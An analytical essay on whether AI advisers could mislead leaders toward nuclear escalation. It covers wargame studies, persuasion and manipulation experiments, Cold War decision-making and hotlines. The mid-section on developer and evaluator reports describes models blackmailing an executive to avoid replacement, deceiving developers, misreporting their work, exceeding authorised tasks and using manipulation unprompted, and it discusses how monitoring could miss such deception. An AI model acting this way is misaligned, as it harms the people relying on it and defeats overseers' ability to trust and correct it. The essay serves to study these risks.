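GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. Models may show more restraint when recommending actions than when playing, but the benchmark also has no opponent, no score and no earlier moves to respond to, and nobody has varied only the model's role.

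When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official could keep asking until he got the answer he wanted, perhaps without realising it. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

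Jensen and colleagues also tested something like a leader's fear by adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear options significantly for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. These increases are much smaller than the effect of deadlines in Payne's games. Because the added sentences also hinted at what to do, the effect of fear alone could be smaller still.

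The multiple-choice format may distort the results too. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A real adviser could suggest waiting for more information, an option the benchmark did not offer.

### Comparisons with people, and how much the set-up matters

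There is little evidence on whether human experts would do better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. The experiment had no nuclear options, and its models are now several generations old.

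Results also vary a lot with simulation design. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented country, and found that all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of wargame and found that two simple changes to the set-up reduced escalation substantially. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

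In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. He gave the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when one side was about to lose a conventional war. Keay thinks we can learn little about real escalation from Payne's results. His own results might partly reflect the material he gave the model, and he doesn't report how often nuclear use occurred.

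In both Keay's simulations and Payne's deadline games, models used nuclear weapons mostly to avoid losing, and less often because an attack seemed imminent. If the same holds when models advise leaders, an AI that leaned towards escalation would do the most damage by recommending limited strikes to a leader who was losing a war. It could do this without exaggerating the enemy's intentions.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked with both Lamparth and Rivera, told Politico that "the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" and that nobody really knows why, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. If she is right, an AI adviser might fail to mention concessions that could give a frightened leader a way out, even if it assessed the enemy accurately.

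### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested how an AI adviser affects a frightened leader. The sycophancy experiments tested real users outside a war scenario, and the war simulations did not include a human leader. Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models as future research. Researchers could test the question directly by giving experienced officials the same intelligence, making some of them more fearful at the start, assigning them an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, and recording their estimates of the likelihood of attack before and after using it. The experiment could not reproduce the fear of losing a capital, but it would show whether their estimates changed and in which direction.

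A researcher could run a cheaper test without officials by giving a model the same intelligence reports twice, once from a user who expects an attack and once from a user who doubts it, and comparing the two estimates. The benchmark came close to doing this, but its questions on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons always include a local official's opinion. Without a version that leaves the opinion out, the results can't show whether it changed the models' answers.

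## Whether an AI would mislead its users on purpose, and how persuasive it could be

A sycophantic AI can feed a fear that a leader already has. To frighten a calm leader, an AI would need both the ability to change beliefs and a disposition to use that ability against the leader's interest. A system can have one without the other, since a persuasive chatbot may argue a case only when a user asks, and a deceptive one may be unconvincing. Researchers have measured the ability directly, in studies with thousands of volunteers. Most evidence about the disposition comes from safety tests and incidents involving coding and other computer work.

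### How well AI persuades strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on opinions, volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or one of six AI models, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research.

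| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

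When the researchers asked people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. But a crisis lasts days or weeks, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remains after that long.

The models seem to have been more persuasive because they made more claims. An AI made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The volunteers were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader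 had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

*Just the Facts* (2026) varied what an AI could say in conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The AI lost much of its effect when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Asking it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but made no detectable difference to its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed much tighter limits, which cut messages from 294 words to 55. A one-page morning briefing is closer to those limits than to a free-flowing chat, so an AI that only drafted a president's briefings would probably lose part of the advantage it had in these experiments.

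### Manipulation and warnings

Persuasion can be honest, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around people's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information. The Google DeepMind researchers had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favored one option, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive.

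On policy and finance, both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. The AI was much less influential on health. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but the extra tactics usually didn't change more minds. The 8.8% is worrying evidence about the model's disposition, because the model used such tactics without instructions once it had a goal. The figure is rough, because another AI did the counting and an honest warning can look like an appeal to fear.

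Appeals to fear were correlated with less belief change, and vilifying other people with more. This may be because the model turned to fear when someone was already resisting. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who screened an AI's drafts only for frightening language might miss the more persuasive drafts, which would portray the adversary as malicious.

Studies disagree about whether a warning protects people from AI persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning did help. The warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present evidence selectively, and one version also told people which side the AI would argue for. The fuller wording may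 explain the different result, or people may respond differently on political questions. Officials advised by a misaligned AI could receive only the general warning, because nobody would know which side it would argue for.

### Why a head of state is a different audience

Treating an agreement score as a probability, though it isn't one, gives a rough sense of scale. A 13-point shift, from 50 to 63, multiplies the odds by 1.7. The same multiplier would raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 5% to only 8%. Moving that leader past a critical probability of 60% would take about seven such conversations, assuming the effect didn't fade and nobody argued the other side. A leader who already put the chance of attack at 50% would pass 60% after one.

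The volunteers heard only one side of the argument, about proposals that most had little stake in. A head of state hears competing accounts from intelligence agencies, ministers and foreign governments, and has often held a view of the adversary for decades. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among more knowledgeable volunteers (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less knowledgeable). That is modest protection, but knowing about a British policy debate is very different from having negotiated with Moscow. The volunteers also chose to take part, had at most £1 at stake, and were talking to strangers, whereas a president might find a trusted aide of 20 years more persuasive than an AI.

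Some differences between the experiments and a leader's situation favor the AI. A volunteer could compare its claims with general knowledge, but a leader often can't check a claim about secret intelligence. A leader would also see the AI as staff and expect analysis rather than advocacy. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether persuasion builds over repeated conversations, and an adviser would have many. Their experiments also used only text, while a deceiver might add forged audio or video.

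The junior analysts and aides who use a chatbot and pass its findings to their superiors are more like the volunteers than a president is, because they have less experience, less time and weaker views.

### What developers and evaluators have reported

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which models from several developers handled email at fictional companies. Some of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The scenarios left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the results are evidence that such behavior is possible but don't help much in estimating how common it is.

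Reports from 2026 describe less dramatic behavior in more ordinary work. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6 found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed more cases in September, some involving models that fabricated information.

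The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber scenarios before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests. Astra sometimes deceived the simulated developers, and sometimes took actions it had reasoned were out of bounds. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected it was in a simulation.

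OpenAI, however, reported from its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, since the institute tested only a narrow set of cyber scenarios. But a government choosing a model for intelligence work would learn little from either test about how the model would describe a foreign adversary.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*,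 the Journal's report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse, so outsiders can't judge how serious the deception was. Still, OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in the launch, so it probably didn't exaggerate its reasons for cancelling it.

The model may not have had a hidden aim. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at finishing jobs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards finished work could produce both the overstepping and the misleading reports.

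Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. An AI that does this might also leave out gaps in the evidence when it reports that an attack is coming.

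Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes similar oversteps, sometimes involving exaggerated claims about what a user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the replies that Anthropic monitored. The model was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. A version without safeguards scored within the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed.

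### Telling error, pleasing and intent apart

A false warning of attack could come from an AI that makes a mistake, tells its users what they want to hear, or deceives them to pursue an aim. A leader who believed the warning would be equally misled in each case.

An AI can be wrong without intending to mislead, like the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. Errors are still common. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored 54 on a test of factual recall and hallucination that runs from −100 to +100.

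A sycophantic AI tries to please its users. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that medical AI tended to resist junior clinicians but follow senior ones, even when the senior clinicians were wrong. In a government, an AI with the same tendency would defer most to the most powerful people.

An AI that misleads people on purpose does so to achieve some aim, which need not be political. If a government trains a warning system by rewarding it when officials act on its alerts, the system could learn to exaggerate threats just to do its job well, as KGB officers in London did when Moscow rewarded alarming reports.

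A reviewer could look for these differences:

| Test | An AI that errs | An AI that pleases | An AI with an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question as a worried user and as a calm one | Similar answers | Answers that follow the user | Answers that lean the same way for both |
| Compare its wrong answers over many cases | Errors in both directions, or one bias on all similar questions | Errors that match what users believed | Errors that favor one outcome, mostly where it matters to the aim |
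| Ask for the same facts when nothing depends on them | The same mistakes | Correct facts, if the user has no stated view | Correct facts that it misstated elsewhere |

The last test could give the strongest evidence of deception, because it can show that the AI had the right information and told its user something else. None of the tests is conclusive, though. A deceptive AI that tailored its case to each reader could look as if it were only telling them what they wanted to hear. An AI that really was doing only that would also misstate facts it can get right elsewhere.

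Suppose a reviewer finds 20 mistakes in an AI's threat assessments, and 15 of them make the enemy look more dangerous. If ordinary errors go either way equally often, and an AI trying to alarm people would err towards alarm 75% of the time, this result is about 14 times more probable if the AI has that aim. A reviewer who began with a 1% suspicion should raise it to about 12%. But an AI could err towards alarm just as often because of a bias from its training data, without intending to mislead anyone. Gemini 3 Flash leaned towards alarm in Payne's games, and nothing suggests it had a reason to. The reviewer also has to know which assessments were mistaken, and finding that out may take years when they concern an enemy's intentions.

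Developers don't always separate these causes. The November 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, no longer lists "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate risks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A government that relied on developers' incident reports would need to ask which kind of failure each one described.

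### No known case of a long political deception

The best reason to doubt that current systems would attempt a long political deception is that no published case shows a model carrying one out. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception, and the oversteps it did find were attempts to complete the user's task. OpenAI's published incidents also mostly concern tests and assigned work. To frighten a calm leader, an AI would probably have to slant its reports for weeks, across many reports and readers, while people could inspect or replace it. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations would find it hard to stay consistent. But copies of the same model might all slant their reports in the same direction without coordinating.

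The more likely monitors are to notice a case, the more reassuring it is that they have found none. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model tends to mislead its users on purpose at 10%. If monitoring would catch this nine times out of ten, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

The true detection rate is unknown. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring also covered work inside an AI company, where people don't usually ask whether a foreign government is about to attack. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable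 across settings.

Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, cites at least 24 sources who said that researchers could not control the most advanced models. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". These sources are a small share of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they may have spoken to Axios because they were the most worried. The prediction is also about what smarter models will be able to do, and is little evidence of whether they would use that ability to start a war.

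## Whether the other advisers in the room would correct a false belief

A head of state in a slow crisis seldom decides alone, so a false estimate of an enemy attack would usually have to survive scrutiny from officials with different jobs and sources. The best record of such a group at work comes from October 1962, after an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

President John F. Kennedy secretly taped most of the meetings. None of the other participants knew, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general, according to Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. A historian of the tapes, writing for History News Network, considers Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, unreliable by comparison.

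### Kennedy's advisers in October 1962

The group that became ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, first met on the morning of 16 October. The JFK Library transcript shows early support for an air strike. Vice President Lyndon Johnson said he would take the missiles out, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon preferred quick action to a public warning. Near the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", which meant bombing the missile sites. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked only after that whether they had definitely ruled out a political approach.

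The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted a bigger attack. On 16 October they agreed that they would rather do nothing than bomb only the medium-range missiles, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Three days later they urged Kennedy to order a surprise air strike on Cuban military targets, according to *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said that a naval blockade would lead straight to war and was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. He expected no Soviet reprisal for an air strike if the United States stood firm. Kennedy expected the Soviets to respond by seizing Berlin, which would leave him no answer except nuclear weapons.

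History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* holds that Kennedy met the Chiefs to tell them he had chosen a blockade, not to consult them. He was certainly leaning toward a blockade, but Bundy later recorded that just after the meeting Kennedy asked him to keep the air strike option open.

Opinion shifted over four days for several reasons. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had said on the first morning that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire. By 19 October analysts judged two sites operational, and McNamara became the main advocate of a blockade followed by negotiation. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions", although he argued that confronting the Soviet Union then was better than doing so later in worse conditions. Some advisers who wanted a strike could accept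 a blockade first, because a strike would still be possible.

On 20 October the advisers were still split four ways, according to Naftali and Zelikow. McNamara warned that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said this was the last chance to destroy them. Kennedy chose the blockade and asked for forces to be ready to bomb the missile sites within two or three days. A week later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for withdrawing the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and most of the advisers objected. Kennedy thought the trade reasonable and secretly agreed to it, telling only a few of them.

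If Kennedy had been forced to decide on the first day, he would probably have bombed Cuba. The extra days helped by giving ExComm, his group of advisers, time to reconsider its response, but the report of missiles in Cuba was true. The episode is therefore good evidence that discussion can restrain a frightened government, but weaker evidence that it can expose a false alarm.

### Facts that the room missed

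The advisers tested the claim that the missiles were medium-range. On 16 October Bundy asked how anyone knew what the missiles were, and said that acting on a bad guess would be catastrophic. McNamara had spent part of the day trying to prove that they were not medium-range, and had failed. The identification rested on photographs, documents from the Soviet officer and Western spy Oleg Penkovsky, and observations of Soviet test firings, so a single error was unlikely to have corrupted all the evidence.

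They did much worse on other points:

- LeMay warned Kennedy that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods. Taylor made a similar argument on 16 October and again on the 20th. The missiles were in fact far too large to move into dense woods, but American officials took several more days to realise this.
- Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, told the group that analysts thought missiles in Cuba would not improve the Soviet strategic position. The analysts had written the opposite, and nobody corrected him.
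- McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000. There were about 42,000.
- Nobody knew that the Soviet force had nearly 100 warheads for short-range nuclear weapons. American reconnaissance found some launchers late in the crisis, but Washington learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there too. An invasion force might have met them on the beaches.

The mistake about the woods mattered most for the decision because it made waiting look worse. More debate in the same room might have corrected Carter, since the estimate was on file, but debate could not have revealed the warheads.

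Secrecy also reduced the number of people who could have noticed an error. The Pentagon stopped sending copies of the U-2 film to the commands that normally examined it, and Kennedy at first wanted only two State Department experts to know. He had good reason to fear a leak, as any leader planning a surprise attack would. An AI that produced a false warning would benefit from the same secrecy without having to arrange it.

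### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis used the missile crisis as a model of good group decision-making. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) he defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. Doubters keep quiet, the group takes silence for consent, and some members shield the leader from unwelcome information. His leading example was the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which Kennedy approved with many of the same advisers. Janis argued that Kennedy did better in 1962 because he brought in outside experts, let subgroups work separately and sometimes stayed away so that people would speak freely.

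Critics object that Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, so he could find symptoms of groupthink wherever a policy had failed. Laboratory tests have supported the theory only in part, and close-knit groups do not reliably decide worse than others. Historians with access to documents released later have explained the Bay of Pigs largely by Kennedy's political worries, including how he would look if he cancelled a plan he had inherited from Eisenhower. A leader can ignore good objections for reasons unrelated to a group's wish for harmony.

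Even a group whose members argue freely may overlook what only one of them knows. In experiments that Garold Stasser and William Titus began in the 1980s, groups had to choose the best of several candidates. When every member had all the facts, most groups chose correctly. When the researchers gave each member only some of the facts, chosen so that the best candidate looked worse, most groups discussed mainly what everybody already knew and chose wrongly.

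### Experiments on hawkish biases

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct three biases that can make leaders more aggressive. People take bigger risks when they are losing. They tend to think a harmful act was deliberate, especially when it did a lot of harm. They also value a proposal less when it comes from an opponent.

Three habits of judgment would make leaders more likely to act on a false warning. A government losing a conventional war would be more willing to gamble, and it might mistake an accident for an attack or dismiss an offer that could have ended the crisis. In three large online experiments, individuals and groups worked on problems that tested for these habits. Some groups had similar members and others had diverse ones, and their decision rules ranged from equal votes to a hierarchy.

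Groups showed about as much bias as individuals did, and neither diversity nor the decision rule fixed it. In *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), Kertzer said that groups may take even more risks than individuals when they are losing.

The participants were ordinary people with no intelligence staff, and everyone in a group received the same description of the problem. The experiments therefore show that discussion doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. They don't test a group in which one member knows that the warning is wrong.

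### Officials in nuclear wargames

Experienced officials have usually been reluctant to use nuclear weapons in wargames. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of games in which senior American officials took part during the Cold War. The study covers 26 games from 1958 to 1972, according to Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019). Players argued about their decisions afterwards, and Pauly counted the reasons they gave for holding back:

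| Reason | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons were not useful or necessary | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

The officials were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Their caution is reassuring compared with Payne's simulations, in which AI models used nuclear weapons in most games, but the scenarios differed. Ludvik notes that the study of the officials' games describes some scenarios in only a few words. Restraint in a game described as a "Poland crisis" may not be surprising, since NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed Hungary in 1956. He also finds about a quarter of the study's coding decisions debatable.

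Fear of retaliation restrains a leader much less once he believes the enemy is about to attack anyway. A false warning would therefore weaken the reason for restraint that officials gave most often. Moral objections don't depend on whether a leader expects an attack, but they came up in only three games.

Fear of losing control of one's own weapons may not be enough to cause nuclear use either. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports a wargame with 580 players in which worry about cyber weaknesses gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons preemptively. The players knew it was a game, though, and nobody told them that missiles would arrive within days.

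### Which advisers a president hears

Advisers influence presidents as well as informing them. Kertzer (2022) presented work with three colleagues on 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were, and argued that advisers' leanings affected what the United States did even though the president had the last word. If a few hawkish advisers can shift policy, an AI that made every adviser's papers a little more hawkish might too, and nobody could single it out as a hawkish voice.

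The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that an experienced team can't make up for an inexperienced leader. A president who knows the subject can tell when advisers are guessing and ask for what is missing. In 2003, George W. Bush had several of his father's advisers but less foreign policy experience than his father had had.

In her later book *The Insiders' Game* (2024), Saunders describes presidents as bargaining with their own advisers, because an adviser's open dissent could cost a president support. Dovish presidents have particular reason to keep hawks on side, because hawks can accuse them of weakness. So a dovish president who doubted a warning of attack might still order some show of force. A dove's doubts are also easy to discount, because people expect them. Doubts from a hawk would carry more weight, so an adviser trying to spread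 fear would gain most by convincing the hawks first.

### Narrow circles

Some leaders have far fewer people to correct them than Kennedy had. From the autumn of 1983 until his death the following February, Yuri Andropov ran the Soviet Union from a hospital, relying on papers and visits from a few colleagues while the Politburo met without him. One of those visitors, the defence minister Dmitry Ustinov, believed in the threat of an American attack. Nobody has shown that the isolation made Andropov more afraid, and the Soviet Union did not strike. But if he had believed a false report during those months, few people could have corrected him.

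Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a very small group. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reportedly learned of it only hours before it began. Three days before the invasion, Putin had made his security council speak one by one on television about recognising two breakaway Ukrainian regions. When the head of foreign intelligence hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly.

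Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that his findings give little reason to expect that a committee would have restrained Putin once the war was going badly. That seems right about gambling on a losing war, but Putin's first mistake was more factual, since he apparently expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. A wider circle, including officers who had to plan the supply lines, might have corrected him if anyone had felt safe speaking up.

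The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls the government and can dismiss or punish its officials, start more conflicts than other regimes. She also found that dictators who answer to a party leadership are about as cautious as democracies. North Korea is the clearest personalist regime with nuclear weapons, and its law comes closest to permitting nuclear use out of fear alone.

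A small circle of advisers also gives an AI fewer ways to mislead the leader, particularly if he reads paper briefings from people he has known for decades. The AI would probably have to mislead the staff who prepare the briefings, and if it did, hardly anyone would be left to object.

### One AI for every adviser

Advisers can correct each other only if they know different things or reason differently. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected before October 1962 that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba, because he couldn't see why else they would install so many air defences there. His analysts, who had much the same reports, had concluded that Moscow would not take the risk.

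Suppose that five advisers each have a 30% chance of noticing that an estimate is false. If they work separately, there is an 83% chance that at least one notices. If all five rely on the same AI summary, and the summary leaves out the reports that would raise doubts, that chance may be close to 30%, or lower. The president would also hear the same conclusion from the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA, and might reasonably think that three institutions had reached it independently.

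No published experiment seems to have tested this with officials, but research in other fields suggests the concern is real. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that when writers received story ideas from an AI, readers rated their stories better, but the stories were more alike. Advisers who drafted their arguments with the same tool might also produce similar arguments.

Using different companies' models may not prevent them from sharing a false belief. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Part of the reason may be that developers train on much the same text. Models learn about nuclear war from what strategists publish, and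 an article in War on the Rocks urges strategists to write with that in mind. Test questions have known answers, and nobody knows whether models' errors about an enemy's intentions are equally correlated.

An honest shared AI could also make a group better at catching mistakes. Groups tend to discuss what every member already knows, but a system with access to every agency's files could raise a report that only the Energy Department had seen. In 1962, such a system could have told Kennedy that Carter had the analysts' view backwards. But the same access would let a misaligned AI choose what every adviser saw.

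Researchers could measure both effects. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* proposes experimental wargames with controlled variables to study how AI affects nuclear decisions. Organisers could give each team a false warning and put the evidence against it in one member's folder. Some teams would share an AI that omitted that evidence, some would have a different AI for each member, and others would have no AI. Researchers would then count how often the member with the folder speaks up and the team listens.

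## Whether leaders can check a fear by speaking to each other

When a leader's advisers all wrongly believe that an enemy is about to attack, the enemy's leader still knows the truth. Governments have set up hotlines so that leaders can reach each other quickly in a crisis. But a government planning a surprise attack would also deny it.

### What a denial is worth

A call that only asks for a denial will usually do almost nothing to reduce a leader's fear of an attack, and will occasionally make it much worse. Suppose a peaceful government would deny planning an attack 99% of the time, and a government about to attack would deny it 95% of the time. A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, so a leader who was 50% sure of an attack would drop to 49%. If the other side didn't answer or wouldn't deny it, the ratio would be 0.05/0.01, or 5, and the leader would go to 83%.

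On 18 October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. This was false, and Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles, but he did not tell Gromyko.

A leader's assurance is more convincing when it comes with an act that an attacker would avoid. Suppose the other leader promises that his bombers will be back at their home bases by evening, where satellites can count them. If an attacker would do this 5% of the time and a peaceful government 60% of the time, seeing the bombers return has a likelihood ratio of 0.083, and the fearful leader's estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 8%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the bombers' return, but the call lets the fearful leader learn where to look and lets the two leaders agree on matching steps.

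A message can also explain a puzzling event. Jets taking off from a carrier near a war might be about to join it, and a message giving their purpose and destination lets the other side compare that explanation with what its radars show. An attacker could also send a false explanation, so an explanation is useful only to the extent that the other side can check it.

### Moscow and Washington

On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. The US embassy in Moscow had to translate, encrypt and cable it, and the last part reached Washington nearly 12 hours after the embassy received the letter. Two days later Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles, partly to save time. *A Crisis in Communication*, published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, traces the idea of the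 hotline between Washington and Moscow to these delays.

Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August, using a teleprinter rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, which gave leaders time to think and a text to reread. The two governments used the link dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks, and in 1983 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". He was praising his own government's system, though, and nobody can show which wars the messages prevented.

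Leaders first made serious use of the link in June 1967, during the war that began with Israel's attack on Egypt. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. Johnson told Kosygin that US aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, and Soviet forces could see that the aircraft did nothing else. Two days later Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria. Johnson answered calmly but also moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast, where the Soviet navy would notice them.

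Faster communication between leaders speeds up threats as well as reassurance. On 23 October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire with Egypt. The next evening the Soviet ambassador delivered a letter in which Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union might have to act alone. American officials had already seen Soviet airborne divisions go on alert, so they took the letter seriously and raised the alert level of US forces around the world, including nuclear forces, without warning Moscow. Soviet leaders chose not to respond in kind, and the crisis passed.

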